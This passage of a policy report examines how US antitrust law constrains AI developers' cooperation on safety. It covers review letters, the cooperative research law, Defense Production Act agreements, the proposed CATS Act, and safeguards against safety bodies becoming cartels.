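Congress would also have to consider what the developers received for accepting safety duties. In 1933 industries accepted rules on wages and hours in exchange for control over prices. AI developers could similarly accept audits in return for an antitrust exemption that also let them coordinate release dates. Legislators might make the exemption temporary to limit the risk, but the steel companies had their code for less than two years and were still cooperating on prices at the end of the decade.

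## Rules that would allow safety cooperation without a bloc

AI developers could cooperate on safety without an exemption as broad as the one industries received in 1933. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller pointed to several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

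Antitrust officials of both parties have said much the same. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

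### The channels that already exist

| Channel | Who approves | Who watches | What the companies gain | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The Antitrust Division, in advance | Nobody routinely | A statement that the division does not now intend to sue | When the division changes its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | The commission or its staff, in advance | Nobody routinely | The agency's view of the plan | When the FTC withdraws it |
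| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody, but the companies notify both agencies | Both agencies, if they choose to investigate | The rule of reason, and no triple damages | When the joint project ends |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president's delegate and the attorney general | Officials who attend the meetings | A defence against antitrust claims | After five years, unless officials renew it |
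| Standards body | The body's participants | Anyone who follows its open procedures | The rule of reason, for the body only | No fixed date |
| Direct regulation | Congress or an agency | The regulator | No liability for obeying a binding rule | When the law expires or Congress repeals it |

A company that asks the Justice Department for a business review gets one of three answers: the department does not currently intend to sue, it will sue, or it declines to say. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggested that no frontier developer had requested a review possibly because they feared the department would decline to say. Even after a favourable answer, the department can sue later, and so can states and private plaintiffs.

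Antitrust reviews and advisory opinions often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which is a long time for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. Its writers helped develop the legislation it recommends, so they have a reason to stress the faults of existing channels. The delay is partly a choice, since in March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

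The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of the 1984 law that made SEMATECH easier to form, covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $60 million, a project that had notified the agencies would owe at most $60 million instead of $180 million. But the Act protects companies only when they are making or carrying out a contract, so it would not protect an engineer who calls a rival about a flaw without one. It also excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict the marketing or distribution of a product.

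Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection under closer supervision. It allows voluntary industry agreements that would normally break antitrust law, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Government officials chair the meetings at which companies draft an agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

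This channel would suit a state that wanted to rule through a bloc, because the president's delegate decides which agreements to sponsor and what they cover. It also works only if the president wants the agreement, and Trump has dismissed the danger that a slowdown is meant to prevent.

A standards body qualifies for the rule of reason only if its procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. A 2004 amendment protects the body but not the companies that take part. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of their planned Standards Authority, it might not qualify, and even if it did, the amendment would not protect the three companies.

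Direct regulation gives the strongest protection, but no federal rule yet requires a delay. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day period for officials to examine new models before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. If several developers agreed to give the government 90 days, their agreement would again fall under section 1.

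### Felstead's proposals and the CATS Act

Felstead wants Congress or the agencies to widen these channels. He makes three main proposals in Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and in his longer paper.

1. Congress would amend the cooperative research law so that it also covered limits on output, if companies could show that the limits reduced a specific risk. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. A newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability could trigger a pause, but a general wish to go more slowly could not.
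2. Congress would copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The new exemption would cover risks from frontier models.
3. The agencies would replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024 and say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

The old guidelines contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could take its place. Felstead doubts that either test would help frontier developers, and Anthropic's share of spending by Ramp's customers is by itself nearly three times the first limit. He therefore suggests a safe harbour based on the subject of the work, whatever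 the size of the companies.

New guidance would be quicker than legislation but weaker. An agency can say how it will use its discretion, and courts may find its reasoning persuasive, but only Congress can create an exemption. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments in early 2026 and had issued no replacement by July. In cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC announced in 2014 that antitrust should not obstruct the sharing of technical threat information. Companies were still uncertain, so Congress passed an exemption the following year.

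A bill now before Congress goes further than information sharing. Six Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or CATS Act, on 23 July, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a Senate version. It would let companies exchange information and help one another against six kinds of risk:

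- theft or weaponisation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious dangers to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
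- weak security that creates one of them or that lets in one of the four countries.

The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to reduce these risks. A company that relied on it would have to prove it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The department could seek an injunction against antitrust violations, or against a good-faith delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

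These are serious safeguards, but a duty to notify is much weaker than the approval that section 708 requires. The department would have to notice a problem and go to court after the delay had already begun. The word "only" would also be hard to apply to companies that have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers earn a combined $10 billion a month and agree to delay their next models for three months. If the new models would have lowered prices by 10 per cent, customers would pay up to $3 billion more during the delay, even if the developers' safety concerns were sincere.

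The clause on distillation raises the same difficulty. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Joint limits on access to new models could slow such copying and keep hacking tools from criminals for longer. They would also hold back the cheap open-weight models that do most to limit the leading developers' prices.

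In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 7 October 2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do favour structured safety talks between rivals as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership. Felstead agrees that the companies should not get a general exemption from antitrust law, but he trusts a narrow statutory one much more than they do.

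### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety should get special protection. The Chamber chose the panel, which it describes as politically broad, and published the answers without saying who gave each one. The answers are a small sample of expert opinion, not a survey of the profession.

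Of the seven respondents in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), six opposed an antitrust exemption, and four of those six wanted guidance from the agencies. The seventh accepted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without one. One opponent said the developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance. Another thought a standards body could address the safety concerns under current law.

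According to the most probing answer, existing law does not simply allow safety to be weighed against lost competition. On this view, the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids that, and agencies that accepted safety as a justification would have to consider many other social goals. Guidance would be better than a statute mainly because the agencies could withdraw it when the technology changed.

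### Three kinds of joint action

Suppose a developer discovers a way to make almost any model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, and warns its rivals. Each rival can fix its own model and still decide for itself what to release, when and at what price. Sharing information on dangerous capabilities is easy to defend mainly because such a warning is valuable even if nobody promises anything in return. The 2014 cybersecurity statement already separates this kind of technical information from information about prices, customers and plans.

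Company lawyers are more cautious than the law seems to require. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been careful even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale to the public. A rule could let them tell each other about a flaw in an unreleased model without disclosing the model's release date.

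Common testing standards are harder to judge. Developers can safely agree on how to measure whether a model helps an amateur hacker, publish the test and leave each company to act on its own score. The danger grows when the score determines whether a model may be sold. aicentral points out that a company that helps set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts agreeing to slow development collectively with investing together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A shared threshold can turn joint research into a collective slowdown, unless a public agency sets the threshold or every company remains free to decide how to respond to a failed test.

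A joint delay of training is hard to arrange because, unlike a warning, it does little good unless rivals also commit to it, and section 1 of the Sherman Act may forbid that commitment. To distinguish such a delay from a cartel's limit on output, officials must judge how serious the danger is, and the developers hold most of the evidence.

The existing channels therefore give little help with a delay. The research law excludes most of it, a review letter would not stop private suits, and section 708 works only if the president is willing to use it. The CATS Act would protect a delay after notice, and a statute that ordered one would protect it completely. In its charter, which raises an older version of the problem, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead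 thinks that arranging the assistance with the rival could amount to an agreement to restrict output.

### What each safeguard would stop

**Open membership** makes it harder for the leading developers to use a safety body to shut out competitors. The Forum has no start-up members. Membership matters most when it brings a commercial benefit, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives its members exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security flaws. But an open body could still agree on a slowdown, which would hold better with fewer competitors outside it. A body that handles dangerous information also cannot admit everyone.

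**Public minutes** make secret bargains riskier and show whether the members discussed safety or release dates. They would not prevent lawful tacit restraint and could assist it, since minutes that recorded each company's training plans would help rivals watch one another, much as publicly opened bids do. The CATS Act would instead shield what companies submit from public disclosure, according to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the attendees, subjects and decisions but keep the technical flaws secret.

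**Government observers** could stop participants in a safety meeting from discussing prices. They would not stop executives from doing so afterwards, and their presence could give the state more power, because one official would learn every developer's weaknesses. That risk is greater if the observers come from an agency that also buys the models. Antitrust officials who report to Congress as well as to the president would be a safer choice.

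**Limits on commercial information** make it harder for members to fix prices and to catch a member that offers secret discounts. The CATS Act would require internal controls on how a company uses what it learns. These limits do much less to prevent companies from coordinating how fast they develop AI, since the technical information a safety body needs also shows how fast a rival is moving. They also do nothing about the cloud contracts through which Google can already see some of Anthropic's prices.

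**Expiry dates** force companies to justify their protection again and stop a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent by neglect. But companies still know how to cooperate after the protection ends, as the steel industry showed. Useful protection can also expire by accident. The 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and Roll Call reported in 2026 that political objections had helped hold up a long-term renewal.

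Every renewal also gives the protected companies something to lobby for together, and none of the five safeguards limits joint lobbying. Google has endorsed the CATS Act, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). A safety body's charter could forbid it to lobby, so that members could not use its staff and meetings to agree on a political position. But the members could still do so in a trade association, where the constitutional right to petition would protect them.

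None of the five rules addresses common ownership either. Google could obey every rule of a safety body and still profit from Anthropic's success through its shares and its sales of Claude. The body could make members disclose their stakes in one another and bar them from voting on tests of rivals they partly own. That would deal with the conflict of interest inside the body, but changing Google's incentives in the market would require limiting the stake itself.
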